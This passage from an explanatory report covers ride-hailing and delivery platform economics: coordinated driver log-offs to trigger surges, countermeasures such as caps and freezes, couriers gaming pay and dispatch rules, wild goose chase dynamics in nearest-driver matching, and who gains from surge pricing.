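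Unlike in this model, drivers in an airport lot are all about equally close to the terminal, so a driver who logs on early faces no long pickups and has more reason to break the agreement. That probably makes airport agreements more fragile, but also more profitable while they last, since drivers can pick up passengers quickly. One driver at Reagan National said that "everyone will get the surge". With up to 150 cars in the lot, whether they all do depends on how many people get off the plane, and neither WJLA nor Youn reports what the drivers earned.

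### Caps, floors, bonuses and freezes

Uber responded to the reports by capping the surge at Reagan National. According to Schröder and colleagues, the cap is why the evening surges in their June data all peak at the same level. The cap limited how much extra riders paid during each surge, but the surges continued.

The researchers think a cap may even encourage log-offs where riders are very sensitive to price. To apply their formulas, suppose two drivers face a demand of 2, the base fare is $10, and each dollar of surge drives away 3 percent of customers. With a maximum surge of $20, a driver who logs off alone raises the fare to $20 but drives away 30 percent of customers, and can expect to earn $8, compared with $10 for staying on. If the other driver has logged off, staying on earns $20 and logging off too earns $12. Both drivers therefore stay on.

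Now suppose the platform caps the surge at $5. A driver who logs off alone raises the fare to $12.50, loses only 7.5 percent of the customers and expects to earn $10.63. If the other driver has logged off, a driver earns $12.75 by logging off too and $12.50 by staying on. Logging off is now the better choice whatever the other driver does, because the cap leaves enough riders for both.

If riders will pay any fare, a cap can have the opposite effect. In the first example, with a demand of 1.5, if the maximum surge is cut from $10 to $3, a driver whose rival logs off earns $11 by staying on and only $9.75 by logging off too, so the agreement fails. A regulator would need to know how riders respond to fares before capping surges.

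Yu and colleagues recommend a price floor instead. Drivers in their model log off when the fare has fallen so low that waiting for the next peak is worth more than a ride now, and a floor keeps the fare from falling that far. As a rule of thumb, they suggest setting the floor at the fare that would attract twice as many riders as the intended steady fare. In the example above, the floor would be $30. But low fares help to clear a surplus of drivers, so the surplus lasts longer with a floor. The proof also assumes that riders arrive at a constant rate, which is not true of people getting off planes.

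A platform could also reward drivers for staying online or penalise them for logging off. *Driver collusion in ride-hailing platforms* (Tripathy, Bai and Heese, 2023) compares a bonus for staying online with a freeze for logging off. Drivers who stay online after finishing a trip get the bonus as extra pay on each further trip. The bonus has to match what they could earn by colluding, so it is worthwhile only if the platform collects at least as much in fares without collusion as with it.

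Under a freeze, a driver who logs off can't log back on for a set time. This costs the platform nothing directly, and in the model a long enough freeze always ends the collusion. Tripathy recommends the shortest freeze that works, since a longer one would interfere with drivers' ordinary activities. At an airport, drivers who know the landing times could get around a freeze by logging off earlier. They could also accept rides on a competing app while they waited, since the Warwick researchers found that most of the drivers they studied used other apps.

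Platforms may not always want to stop the practice, because they take a share of the surge. In Tripathy's numerical illustration, scaled to an ordinary fare of $10, the surge fare is about $72. The platform keeps 20 percent of the ordinary fare ($2.00) and 10 percent of the surge fare ($7.18), so it earns more during the surge unless the log-offs eliminate more than 72 percent of its trips. Tripathy suggests that such gains may explain why platforms have not acted more forcefully. But the gain in this example depends on a sevenfold fare. The surges at Reagan National were much smaller, at $10 to $19, so Uber may have gained little or nothing from them.

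In their second model, Bai, Heese and Tripathy (2023) let the platform choose its prices instead of taking them as given, and reach a less reassuring conclusion for platforms. They find in *Hiding in plain sight* that collusion can substantially harm the platform and its customers, especially where potential demand is large and few other drivers are nearby. They advise platforms to set prices as if every driver might collude, because this precaution costs little if few drivers do, whereas ignoring widespread collusion can be expensive.

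### Evidence that the practice continues

At least one drivers' organisation was still promoting the tactic in 2023. In *Once Upon a Lack of Surge*, Nicole Moore (2023), the president of Rideshare Drivers United, tells what she calls a fairy tale about drivers at a large California airport who honk their horns and switch off their apps on a Friday afternoon. A $5 surge appears within ten minutes, and a $25 surge twenty minutes later. Moore asks readers to pass the story on, so it is better evidence that the organisation wanted drivers to log off together than that any of them did.

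The drivers in Moore's story also complain that passengers are already paying surge fares but drivers get none of the extra money. If a platform sets pay separately from fares, a log-off that raises fares may not raise pay. To earn more, drivers then have to raise the surge shown in their own app, and that surge may follow a different rule from the one for fares.

There is little public evidence from 2025 and 2026 on coordinated log-offs. Wang and Fielbaum (2026) treat the practice as an established fact, but the four studies they cite for it date from 2020 to 2023, so it is unclear whether drivers can still trigger a surge this way under current pricing.

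Drivers still organise log-offs for other reasons. According to DM News' *Uber Drivers Call for Nationwide Strike on 12 January 2026*, a message on social media urged Uber drivers across the United Kingdom to log off from 7 a.m. to 2 p.m. in protest at low pay, and said they could work for competitors such as Bolt in the meantime. Any surge pay on Uber during the strike would have gone to the drivers who ignored it.

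## How drivers and couriers exploit pay formulas and nearest-worker dispatch

Drivers can profit from surge pricing without creating the surge, by choosing which trips to accept while it lasts. Ride-hailing companies long used multiplicative surge, which multiplies a trip's normal pay. At twice the normal rate, a $5 trip pays $10 and a $20 trip pays $40. Uber later introduced additive surge, which adds the same dollar amount to every trip, with some adjustment for very long ones. Even when the two formulas cost a company the same in total, they can give drivers different reasons to refuse a ride.

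### Why a driver would turn down a short trip at double pay

Multiplicative surge pays the same for every minute with a passenger. Garg and Nazerzadeh prove that this would be neutral if market conditions never changed, because a driver who held out for long trips would spend more time waiting, and the waiting would cancel the gain.

Surges often end within minutes, but a driver's pay depends on conditions when the trip began. A driver on a long trip therefore keeps earning the surge rate after the surge ends. A driver who takes a short trip can finish it after the surge is over and miss the last chance of a long trip at the surge rate.

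Suppose ordinary pay is 50 cents a minute, a surge doubles it, and a driver gets a request for a 10-minute trip. The surge will last just long enough for one more request, five minutes later, which is equally likely to be for a 10-minute or a 40-minute trip. After the surge, the driver averages 40 cents a minute, including waiting time.

Over the next 45 minutes, a driver who accepts earns $10 from the trip and $14 afterwards, for a total of $24. A driver who declines earns $22 if the next trip is short and $40 if it is long, an average of $31. Declining pays better on average, even though a rider is waiting and the fare has doubled.

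Suppose the company replaces the doubling with a flat bonus. Doubling adds $5 to the short trip and $20 to the long one, so a bonus of $12.50 on each costs the same on average.

| Surge formula | Accept the short trip | Decline it and wait |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pay doubled | $24.00 | $31.00 |
| Ordinary pay plus $12.50 | $31.50 | $31.00 |

With the flat bonus, the driver does slightly better by accepting. The driver would also accept a 40-minute trip, so in this example the rule is incentive compatible.

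If the surge lasts all evening, a flat bonus gives drivers a reason to turn down longer trips. With a request every five minutes on average, a driver who accepts everything earns $50 an hour under either formula. Under the flat bonus, a driver who takes only the 10-minute trips collects the bonus more often and earns $52.50. Under multiplicative surge, drivers gain nothing by taking only short trips or only long ones. Garg and Nazerzadeh find that additive surge, the flat bonus, works better when surges are short and rare, as they usually are, and that multiplicative surge may be preferable when they are long and predictable.

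Their exact payment rule adjusts the bonus to the length of the trip:

pay = mτ + z × q(τ)

Here τ is the trip's length, m a rate per minute and z a dollar amount. The last term, q(τ), is the probability that the market will have switched between surge and ordinary conditions by the time the trip ends. In the paper's main illustration, surges last 15 minutes on average and the periods between them last an hour. For a trip that starts in a surge, q is 45 percent at 10 minutes and 77 percent at 40 minutes, and it never exceeds 80 percent. The bonus rises steeply with trip length at first, then levels off, so a flat bonus is a good approximation for most trips but pays too much for the shortest.

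The exact rule also covers ordinary periods, when drivers are tempted to decline long trips instead. A long trip could make them miss the next surge, so long trips have to pay more per minute than short ones. But when surge earnings are far above ordinary earnings, no formula for ordinary trips will get drivers to accept them all, because they earn more by waiting for a surge.

### What is known about the switch to a flat bonus

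Uber had begun moving to additive surge by 2019, and Garg and Nazerzadeh describe their theory as the foundation for the new surge design. Nazerzadeh worked at both Uber and the University of Southern California.

They tested the idea on data from RideAustin, a nonprofit ride-hailing company in Texas that used multiplicative surge. The data covered 503,383 trips by 3,811 drivers over about eight weeks in 2017. For each trip, the researchers looked for a second driver who was free nearby when the request came in, and compared the two drivers' earnings over the next 90 minutes. The researchers used the second driver's earnings to estimate what the first would have made by declining the trip.

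Even at high surge levels, drivers would often have earned more by rejecting short trips. The researchers then recalculated every payment with a flat bonus, keeping the total cost at each surge level unchanged. During high surges, this raised the value of short trips by about $15 an hour.

The exercise shows that additive surge would have removed much of the reason to refuse short trips, but the drivers in the data had all worked under the old formula, so it can't show whether they would have refused fewer. It also covers only trips that drivers had accepted. In many places, Uber drivers couldn't see a trip's length before picking up the rider, so those who wanted to avoid short trips had to phone ahead or cancel on arrival.

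### Longer routes to the airport

Multiplicative surge also raises the reward for taking a longer route. In New York in 2016, UberX, Uber's standard service, charged $1.75 a mile and 35 cents a minute, multiplied by any surge. An unnecessary mile that took two minutes added $2.45 to an ordinary fare and $4.90 to a fare at double the normal rate. With additive surge, it would have added $2.45 in both cases.

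Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi (2018), in *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?*, looked for such detours in New York. A driver may take a long route because a road is closed, so the researchers paired each Uber trip with a taxi trip that began within 15 minutes of it. Both trips had to start on the same street, near the same junction and in the same direction of traffic, and their destinations had to match in the same way. At airports, the researchers matched trips by terminal. Both drivers in a pair faced the same best route, even though the researchers couldn't observe it.

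The researchers found 95,357 pairs of taxi and Uber trips in the first half of 2016. On airport trips where both vehicles charged by distance, taxi routes were about 7.4 percent longer, relative to Uber routes, than on other trips. This gap shrank by 2.2 to 2.6 percentage points when Uber's fares doubled. The researchers conclude that Uber drivers made more detours on airport trips when surge pricing was high. Surge pricing made no difference on non-airport trips.

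The gap would also shrink during surges if taxi drivers made fewer detours then. Surges tend to come when many people want a ride, and a taxi driver who can find another passenger quickly has less to gain from a long route. Trips between Manhattan and John F. Kennedy airport partly test this explanation, because taxi drivers charged a flat fare and had no reason to detour, while Uber still charged by distance. Surge had no clear effect on the gap on those trips. That fits the taxi-driver explanation, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small effect on Uber drivers.

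Even if the researchers' interpretation is right, passengers lost little. The researchers estimate that Uber passengers across the city lost $1,200 and 13 hours a day to detours on surge-priced airport trips, or about 74 cents and half a minute a trip. Taxi passengers paid about 30 times as much in total for detours. Liu and colleagues also followed 1,892 taxi drivers who had made detours and later switched to Uber, and found little evidence that they kept making them. Uber passengers can watch the route on their phones and complain in the app, which probably explains much of the difference. Uber supplied the data, and Dowlatabadi worked there.

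### Which trips drivers accept

Drivers consider more than trip length. In *Ride Acceptance Behaviour of Ride-sourcing Drivers*, Ashkrof, Correia and colleagues (2021) asked 576 Uber and Lyft drivers in the United States whether they would accept hypothetical requests. Drivers disliked long pickups, which are usually unpaid. On average, they wanted an extra 50 cents of surge for each additional minute of driving to the rider. Part-time drivers wanted 65 cents and full-time drivers 25.

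The drivers were more selective in the evening peak, on Fridays and at weekends, when another request would probably come soon. This agrees with the model, in which drivers lose less by declining a trip when requests are frequent. Drivers in their first year accepted more often, perhaps because they hadn't yet learned which trips to avoid. These are survey answers, and drivers who need the money may choose differently on the road.

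California provides evidence from real trips, though it is hard to interpret. Fortune (2020) reported in January that Uber was changing its app there in response to a new law designed to reclassify gig workers as employees. Drivers would see their likely earnings before accepting a trip, and Uber would no longer punish them for refusing. Uber also told drivers that surge would again be a multiple of the fare. These changes gave drivers a reason to choose trips by length and the information to do so.

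According to Fox Business' *Uber considers ending fare-setting policy for California drivers*, Uber later said that a third of its California drivers were refusing more than 80 percent of requests. Company figures reported by Verdict show that about a fifth of would-be passengers couldn't get a ride, seven times the earlier share, and that the weekly rate of completed rides at the San Francisco and Los Angeles airports fell by 60 percent.

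Uber published these numbers while it was deciding whether to withdraw the changes, and they come from a period that includes the pandemic. Uber had also let California drivers set their own fare multiplier, and Uber (2021) reported that 80 percent of riders matched with a driver charging above the standard fare declined the ride and did not request another. These figures don't show how much of the trouble came from the surge formula.

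In April 2021 Uber ended driver-set multipliers in California and returned to showing surge as a dollar amount. In May it limited advance details of the fare, destination and distance to drivers who had accepted at least five of their last ten requests. Pickup times had risen by 56 percent, and Uber said that tests of this limit had improved them, but it didn't say how large the improvement was. The Markup (2021) described a driver, Hector Castellanos, whose system for choosing work had served him well until Uber changed the app. Uber now tells drivers that an offer may still show surge as a multiplier, or as an added amount or part of an upfront fare.

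Selective drivers leave the trips they reject to other drivers. UCLA Anderson Review summarises a study of surge pricing in which drivers sought out surge fares and neglected ordinary ones. So many drivers moved into surge areas that full-time drivers earned less than comparable drivers in a city without surge pricing. Most of the gains went to part-time drivers, who could add working days.

### DoorDash couriers who declined so that offers would rise

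DoorDash is the largest food-delivery company in the United States. Two of its couriers in Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, noticed that when one courier declined an order, the company offered it to the next for slightly more. This gave couriers a reason to refuse work even when they had no better offer. In October 2019 the two started a Facebook group called #DeclineNow and urged members to reject anything under $7, when the minimum offer was about $3. The group had 40,000 members, according to Bloomberg's *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021).

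When a courier declines an order, the higher offer goes to someone else. Members therefore gain from the rule only if other couriers also decline, and a courier who ignores the campaign can pick up orders whose pay the members have raised. The group's moderators suspended people who questioned the $7 minimum. Veena Dubal, a law professor who studies gig work, thought shaming might partly explain whatever success the group had, but doubted that it could last, since DoorDash could use bonuses to attract new couriers who didn't know about the campaign.

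The campaign is well documented, but its effect on pay is unclear. Members said they had raised pay across the country, but Bloomberg found no reliable way to measure this. Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* reports an informal comparison organised by couriers, in which those who accepted every order made $12.41 an hour before expenses and those who were selective made $21.15. But selective couriers would earn more by skipping the worst orders, even if refusals never raised an offer. Testing the campaign's claim would require following the same order from one courier to the next and recording the pay offered each time.

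DoorDash told Bloomberg that couriers were free to reject orders, but that coordinated declining slowed deliveries. It gave "Top Dasher" status to couriers who accepted at least 70 percent of offers and met other targets. It showed couriers only a guaranteed minimum before they accepted, so an order listed at $13 might turn out to pay $20 with the full tip. DoorDash said this gave more couriers a chance at valuable orders. Hiding the full amount also made the $7 rule harder to follow, and some couriers ran an old version of the app that revealed the total.

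If the campaign worked, DoorDash paid more in base pay and customers waited longer for their food. Members in quiet areas may also have been worse off. Amy Lee, a courier and blogger in the Dallas suburbs, agreed that selective declining worked but objected to a single minimum for places with different living costs and order volumes.

### Phones in trees outside Whole Foods

In 2020, couriers in the Chicago area hung smartphones in trees to exploit a dispatch rule that favoured whoever was closest. They used Amazon Flex, an app through which people deliver Amazon orders in their own cars. Couriers near the pickup point had a head start on its "instant offers", which start right away. The Star's *Amazon drivers are hanging smartphones in trees to get more work* (2020), taken from Bloomberg, includes a photograph of phones in a tree outside a Whole Foods, one of Amazon's supermarkets, in Evanston,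 Illinois.

Bloomberg's *Amazon Drivers Say Smartphones-In-Trees Scheme Has Been Thwarted* describes how drivers hung phones in a tree by the shop door to get delivery offers first. Where reception was good, Amazon's system could locate a phone to within about 20 feet, so the phones in the tree received offers before drivers parked a block away. The participants synced their own phones with those in the tree and waited nearby. They also used software that constantly monitored Amazon's dispatch network. A split-second lead could win a delivery that paid as little as $15, plus any tip.

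The system used the phone's location to estimate how soon a courier could collect the order, but the scheme separated the phone from the courier. Customers probably noticed little, since the couriers were close by. The scheme mainly hurt other couriers. Several drivers a few miles from a Whole Foods said work had been scarce for weeks and picked up when the scheme seemed to end. According to a person familiar with the system, Amazon's executives discussed ways to spread the work around when they designed it, but gave fast delivery the highest priority. The scheme may therefore have made the distribution of work less even while barely slowing deliveries.

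There is good evidence that the phones existed, both from the photograph and from drivers in Las Vegas and the Washington area who reported seeing phones outside Whole Foods shops. It is not known how many couriers took part or how many orders they won. The evidence that Amazon fixed the problem is indirect. In the week of Bloomberg's first report, phones disappeared from one site near Chicago, and a driver in Tennessee who lived next to a Whole Foods stopped getting his usual morning offers. Amazon had promised drivers an investigation but wouldn't say whether it had changed anything.

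Bloomberg's source suggested creating a dead zone around each shop, so that offers would go to drivers within a few miles but not to those in the car park. That would make it useless to hang phones in the trees, but it would also slow deliveries, because drivers would have to come from further away.

Amazon's current rule similarly widens the area. Amazon Flex (2025) advises couriers to go online within 15 minutes of the pickup site. It sends each offer to one courier at a time and allows about two minutes to accept, so reacting quickly to an offer no longer helps. Couriers still compete on speed for delivery shifts booked in advance, and some use software to book them. Amazon Flex's *Helping you get more delivery blocks by removing bots* (2024) reports that the company stopped more than 200 million automated attempts to book such shifts in six months.

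### When declining work is gaming

Placing a phone in a tree is gaming by almost any standard, because it gives the dispatcher a false location. An unnecessary detour also clearly counts, because the passenger pays for the extra distance. Refusing a job is harder to call gaming, because it involves no false information and the companies tell drivers and couriers that they may do it.

A system that raises an offer until somebody accepts depends on refusals to show when the pay is too low. A courier who declines $3.50 because the trip isn't worth the petrol and the time is using the system as intended. A courier who would take the job at that price but declines only to push the pay up is closer to gaming it. Like drivers who log off together, such couriers make labour look scarcer than it is. But people ordinarily bargain this way, and a company that opens with a low offer and raises it only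 after a refusal is bargaining too. #DeclineNow attracted couriers with both motives, and DoorDash could not tell from a declined order alone which motive a courier had.

Uber changed its view of drivers' refusals in California as its legal position changed. It gave drivers more freedom to refuse trips while it was fighting to keep them classed as contractors. In November 2020 voters passed Proposition 22, which exempted Uber from reclassifying them. Vice argued that Uber then no longer benefited from these freedoms and used unreliable service as its reason for removing them. If Uber's figures are right, though, the refusals did leave riders without cars.

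Under the 2021 rule, a driver could still decline half of all requests without penalty, but declining more meant losing the details needed to choose well. DoorDash's app also allowed refusals, but required a reason for each. When Levy declined a $3.50 order from the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A while talking to Bloomberg, he pointed out that the list of reasons didn't include low pay.

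## How instant matching can send drivers on ever longer pickups

A rule that gives work to whoever is nearest can also fail when nobody is trying to game it. Under first-dispatch matching, a ride-hailing platform assigns each request to the nearest idle driver as soon as the request arrives. Riders see a car on the map within seconds, and the platform can report that it found a driver for nearly everyone. But when drivers are scarce, the nearest one may be 15 minutes away and can't serve anyone closer during that drive.

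In *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017) named the problem after these long pickups. The economist Richard Arnott had found it in a 1996 model of taxi dispatch but treated it as a theoretical curiosity. Castillo and colleagues show that under first dispatch, the problem is unavoidable when demand is high and fares are low.

### Where a hundred drivers spend their time

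Every logged-in driver is either idle, on the way to a rider or carrying one. Let N be the number of drivers, I the number who are idle, T the average pickup time and t the average trip time. If the market completes Q trips a minute, then on average QT drivers are on their way to riders and Qt are carrying them. So N = I + QT + Qt, which rearranges to

Q = (N − I) / (T + t)

The rate of completed trips is the number of busy drivers divided by the time each trip keeps a driver busy. Putting more idle drivers to work increases the number of busy drivers, but it also makes each trip take longer, because the nearest remaining idle driver is then further from the next rider. If idle drivers are scattered over a flat area and drive in straight lines at a steady speed, having four times as many of them halves the pickup time.

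Suppose there are 100 drivers, trips take 15 minutes and the pickup time is 30 minutes divided by the square root of I.

| Idle drivers | Pickup time | On the way to riders | Carrying riders | Trips per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 5 min | 16 | 48 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 7.5 min | 28 | 56 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 15 min | 48 | 48 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 30 min | 66 | 33 | 2.2 |

The market completes the most trips with about 15 idle drivers. It completes no more trips with 4 idle drivers than with 36, and riders wait three times as long with 4. With only one idle driver, two-thirds of the assigned drivers are driving empty cars to distant riders, though the fleet might look well used because 99 percent of drivers have an assignment.

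Street-hailed taxis don't have this problem. The trip begins as soon as the rider finds the taxi, so T drops out of the formula and fewer idle taxis always means more trips.

The formula also helps settle a dispute between Uber and the *New York Times*. The *Times* had concluded from a simulation it published that faster pickups require a larger share of drivers to sit idle. Uber called this "simply not true" and said that in its five largest American markets, pickup times and idle time had fallen together as business grew. The *Times* is right if the number of drivers is fixed. But if the number of drivers in the same area doubles to 200 and 25 of them are idle, the idle share falls from 16 to 12.5 percent and the pickup time from 7.5 to 6 minutes. Uber's claim therefore holds for a growing market, as long as demand more than doubles when the number of drivers doubles.

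### Why the market can settle in the worse state

A wild goose chase can persist even though long waits put riders off. Suppose that 5 riders a minute would request a car if pickup were immediate, and that each minute of pickup time reduces this number by 0.12. With 16 idle drivers, 4.1 riders a minute request a car but drivers can complete only 3.7 trips, so the platform keeps assigning idle drivers until only 4 are left. The pickup time is then 15 minutes, and requests and completed trips balance at 3.2 a minute.

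If another driver becomes free, pickups get a little shorter, so more riders request a car and soon occupy the spare driver. With these numbers, requests and trips don't balance at any higher number of idle drivers, so the market can't settle into a better state.

Drivers can make matters worse by leaving. In this state each driver completes 1.9 trips an hour, compared with 2.2 when 16 are idle. If ten drivers go home because of the lower earnings, the pickup time rises to about 22 minutes and the market completes only 2.4 trips a minute. Losing a tenth of the drivers thus removes a quarter of the trips, and the remaining drivers average 1.6 trips an hour. This feedback loop may develop slowly, since drivers can take a while to respond to a change in earnings.

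A higher fare reverses the process. If it puts off one rider in eleven, whatever the pickup time, about 16 of the original 100 drivers end up idle, the pickup time halves to 7.5 minutes, and the market completes 3.7 trips a minute instead of 3.2. The higher price increases sales, whereas it would normally reduce them. Castillo and colleagues prove that raising the fare increases trips in every wild goose chase in their model, and that a high enough fare always ends one.

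### Uber's records from Manhattan

Castillo and colleagues tested the theory using Uber's Manhattan records from December 2016 to February 2017. For each half-hour, they knew how many minutes drivers spent idle, driving to riders and carrying them, and how many people opened the app.

They defined slack as the number of idle drivers divided by the number on their way to pick up riders. In the example above, a wild goose chase begins when slack falls below one half. They estimated that the threshold in Manhattan is between a quarter and a half, depending on conditions. Slack was below a half in 11.4 percent of the half-hours and below a quarter in 1.36 percent, so surge pricing was preventing the problem most of the time, but not always.

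When idle drivers were plentiful, 10 to 15 percent of requests didn't end in a completed trip. This share began to rise sharply as slack approached a half, mainly because more riders cancelled. Uber still rarely failed to find a driver for a request, partly because the app warned people when no car was nearby. A manager who watched only the share of requests matched would have seen little wrong.

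The researchers acknowledge that some of this pattern is arithmetic, because few drivers tend to be idle when many trips fail. The sudden change near the predicted threshold is better evidence. The researchers also sorted the half-hours into five groups by the number of drivers working. In the three groups with the fewest drivers, completed trips clearly fell once the pickup time passed about five minutes. In the other two, the curve was closer to flat.

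Surge pricing seems to have responded late. Service began to deteriorate when slack fell to around 0.5, but fares rose steeply only when it fell below about 0.3. The researchers suggest that Uber might have done better by raising fares sooner.

These figures come from a 2017 draft. The published version, *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2025), also concludes that real markets are prone to wild goose chases, which drastically reduce the benefits to everyone involved.

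### Gaps that widen even under the best matching

Castillo and colleagues assume in their model that idle drivers are spread uniformly over the area. Fielbaum, Cominetti and Correa (2026) show in *The Increasing Gap Dynamics in a General Spatial Matching Model* that matching itself makes them less evenly spread.

Suppose four idle drivers wait 2 km apart on a ring road 8 km long. On average, a rider is 0.5 km from the nearest driver. When one driver leaves to collect a rider, a 4 km gap opens. Another driver then finishes a trip, say in the middle of one of the remaining 2 km gaps. The gaps are now 4, 2, 1 and 1 km, and the average distance has risen to 0.69 km. The next rider has an even chance of appearing in the 4 km gap. If that happens, the nearest driver will leave from one end of the gap, widening it to 5 or 6 km.

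Fielbaum and colleagues call this process increasing gap dynamics. The gaps don't grow forever, because drivers sometimes finish a trip inside a long gap and split it. But in simulations of a ring, the drivers end up less evenly spread than if placed at random.

A better dispatch rule could sometimes leave a driver at the edge of a long gap in place and send the driver on the rider's other side. But the researchers prove that on a ring, even the best rule always sends one of the two drivers adjacent to the rider, so a rider in a long gap still makes it longer. They also worked out the best rule for some small cases. With four drivers on a ring of eight positions and a longest gap of 4, the expected longest gap after the next ride was 4.34 under nearest-driver matching and 4.18 under the best rule. With three to seven drivers, nearest-driver matching made pickups only 2 to 9.5 percent longer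 on average than the best rule.

They then simulated Manhattan with 1,500 vehicles, evenly spread at first, and 14,213 real requests from one hour of the morning peak. The average wait rose and then levelled off. The vehicles were becoming less evenly spread. A shortage of vehicles can't explain the longer waits, because the number of idle vehicles was also rising for part of the time that waits were rising.

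The simulation is less informative about wild goose chases because it never had the kind of shortage that Castillo and colleagues describe. The researchers spread the hour's requests over five hours and chose a fleet large enough to serve all of them. In the draft's abstract, Fielbaum and colleagues blamed the gaps for wild goose chases, but in the published version they added "when this phenomenon occurs". Wider gaps would at least make a wild goose chase more likely, because they lengthen pickups for any given number of idle drivers. If they made every pickup in the earlier example 20 percent longer, the fleet would complete 3.5 trips a minute with 16 drivers idle, instead of 3.7.

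### What each repair gives up

Most repairs keep some drivers idle when demand is high, either by putting riders off or by making them wait.

| Repair | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| One high fare at all hours | Cheap rides when drivers are plentiful |
| Surge pricing | Predictable fares |
| Refusing some requests at random | Rides for some people who need them most |
| A small maximum pickup radius | A ride for anyone with no driver nearby |
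| Batched matching or a queue | An immediate match |

A single fare has to be high enough for the busiest hours. Castillo and colleagues fitted their model to Manhattan to find the fares with the greatest total benefit for riders, drivers and the platform. The best single fare was higher than the best surge fare in all but seven of the hours they studied. In a simpler comparison of late morning and early evening, surge pricing raised the evening fare by only 3 percent and cut the morning fare by 38 percent.

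The best single fare is so high because setting the fare too low does much more harm than setting it too high. A fare 30 percent above the best level reduced the total benefit by less than 4 percent, while a fare 30 percent below it reduced the benefit by 41 percent. These numbers depend on estimates from other studies of how riders and drivers respond to fares.

The share of requests matched can mislead, most clearly when a platform refuses some requests. In the earlier example, the platform could turn away one request in eleven at random and keep 16 drivers idle. The share matched would fall from 100 to 91 percent, but completed trips would rise by 17 percent. A higher fare can produce the same number of trips by turning away the people least willing to pay. Economists usually consider this more efficient than refusing requests at random, though willingness to pay depends on a rider's income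 as well as the urgency of the trip.

A maximum pickup radius excludes the riders whose pickups would take longest. In 2017 Uber limited pickups to about 20 minutes to prevent extreme cases rather than to manage shortages. Such a limit would do little to shorten the 15-minute average pickup in the example. A smaller radius could prevent wild goose chases, but riders outside it would wait in a queue or go without a car.

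Uber's product leaders told the researchers that they would be reluctant to stop showing riders a car immediately. The summary of the paper on Uber's website, *Surge pricing solves the wild goose chase* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2018), says that the alternatives to higher prices would undermine ride-hailing's "brand promise". Some of the case for surge pricing therefore rests on a decision about what to promise riders. DiDi made a different choice in China, where it stopped using surge pricing and introduced queues, according to a 2020 draft of Castillo's *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*

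Batched matching also delays the match so that a closer driver might become free. Lyft's batches last only a few seconds, while a pickup takes several minutes. Fielbaum and colleagues simulated six-minute batches on a network of ring roads and radial streets. Drivers travelled shorter distances to riders, but riders waited longer overall and the gaps still widened.

Castillo and colleagues find that some changes to the matching algorithm can prevent wild goose chases, though surge pricing works better. Fielbaum and colleagues argue that no matching algorithm could do much about the gaps in driver coverage. Both can be right, because limiting matches to a small radius can rule out very long pickups without spreading drivers more evenly. A platform could also move idle cars into the gaps, but it has few to move during a shortage.

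Surge pricing has a further weakness, since drivers can trigger it by logging off together.

### Who gains from surge pricing

Castillo revised the figures in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* several times. The published version (Castillo, 2025) compares surge pricing with a uniform fare level chosen by Uber. It estimates that for every $100 of gross revenue, surge pricing leaves riders $3.57 better off, drivers 98 cents worse off and Uber's current profits 50 cents lower, for a total benefit of $2.15.

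Riders' gains were larger in earlier drafts, at $6.52 in the version quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Who benefits from Uber surge pricing?* (2019) and $5.25 in the October 2020 version. But in each of these versions, riders gained while drivers and Uber lost.

The data in the October 2020 draft cover about half a million trips in central Houston over three and a half weeks in 2017, when Uber had no ride-hailing competitor there. Drivers spent 33.5 percent of their time available and 20.6 percent on the way to riders. The ratio of the two, the average slack, was about 1.6. This is well above the danger level, though an average can hide brief local shortages.

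Castillo gave three reasons why surge pricing benefits riders but not drivers. It saves both groups time, but riders value theirs more because they often request a car when they are in a hurry. It also directs scarce cars to the riders willing to pay most, while drivers care less about which rider they get. Finally, it lets Uber charge lower fares on average, because a uniform fare has to be high enough to prevent wild goose chases.

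The last reason depends on Castillo's assumption in that draft that Uber would replace surge pricing with the uniform fare that was best for riders. That fare was higher than the average fare with surge pricing. If a regulator banned surge pricing and also held fares at their ordinary level, drivers wouldn't get the higher fare, and Houston might have more wild goose chases.

In the published version, riders at all income levels gain, and drivers who work long hours, especially women, lose the most. Other research has also found that surge pricing mostly benefits part-time drivers. The South China Morning Post's *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?* reports that surge pricing raised total revenue by 13.7 percent but the number of drivers by 20 percent, and that full-time drivers earned 7.8 percent less a week.

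Uber supplied the data for both the Manhattan and Houston studies. Knoepfle worked at Uber and Weyl at Microsoft. A December 2016 draft of the Manhattan study, *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* (Castillo and Weyl, 2016), lists only Castillo and Weyl as authors, while the July 2017 draft adds Knoepfle. Castillo's January 2021 CV lists no job at Uber, though the Houston draft includes thanks to several Uber employees for their help. The published Manhattan study lists the Kapnick and Knight foundations as its funders.

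Uber has an interest in these results, though these ties don't make them wrong. Several cities had banned or capped surge pricing, and a finding that it helps riders while reducing Uber's current profits is useful to a company accused of price gouging. The finding that drivers lose is less convenient for the company.

Other researchers can check only part of the Houston work. The journal *Econometrica* let Castillo withhold some of the data because of restrictions on access or republication. The public files include a synthetic dataset that researchers can use to run the code, but it isn't designed to reproduce the published results.

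## Delivery deadlines that tightened as riders met them

Ride-hailing drivers lose time on a long pickup but seldom pay a fine for arriving late. Riders for Meituan and Ele.me, the two companies that dominate food delivery in China, had a deadline for every order and lost money when they missed it. In 2020 each company had about three million riders, mostly on electric bikes and scooters. The time allowed for a given distance had been shrinking for years, and many riders said they could meet their deadlines only by speeding, running red lights or riding against the traffic.

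Meituan says its dispatch system is meant to serve both customers, who want their food within the promised time, and couriers, who want decent wages "in a safe and stable environment" (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2024, *Meituan’s Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms...*). Meituan can check punctuality on every order because it knows when the food arrived. Safety is harder to measure, because a rider who runs a red light may leave no trace in the company's data except a shorter delivery time.

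### What a late delivery cost

When a customer orders, Meituan predicts when the food will arrive. The prediction has to cover the trip to the restaurant, the wait for the food, the ride to the customer and the walk to the door. Meituan trained a deep-learning model on past deliveries and then added minutes to orders that were hard to predict. In training, each minute of error counted as 1.8 in one direction and 1.2 in the other.

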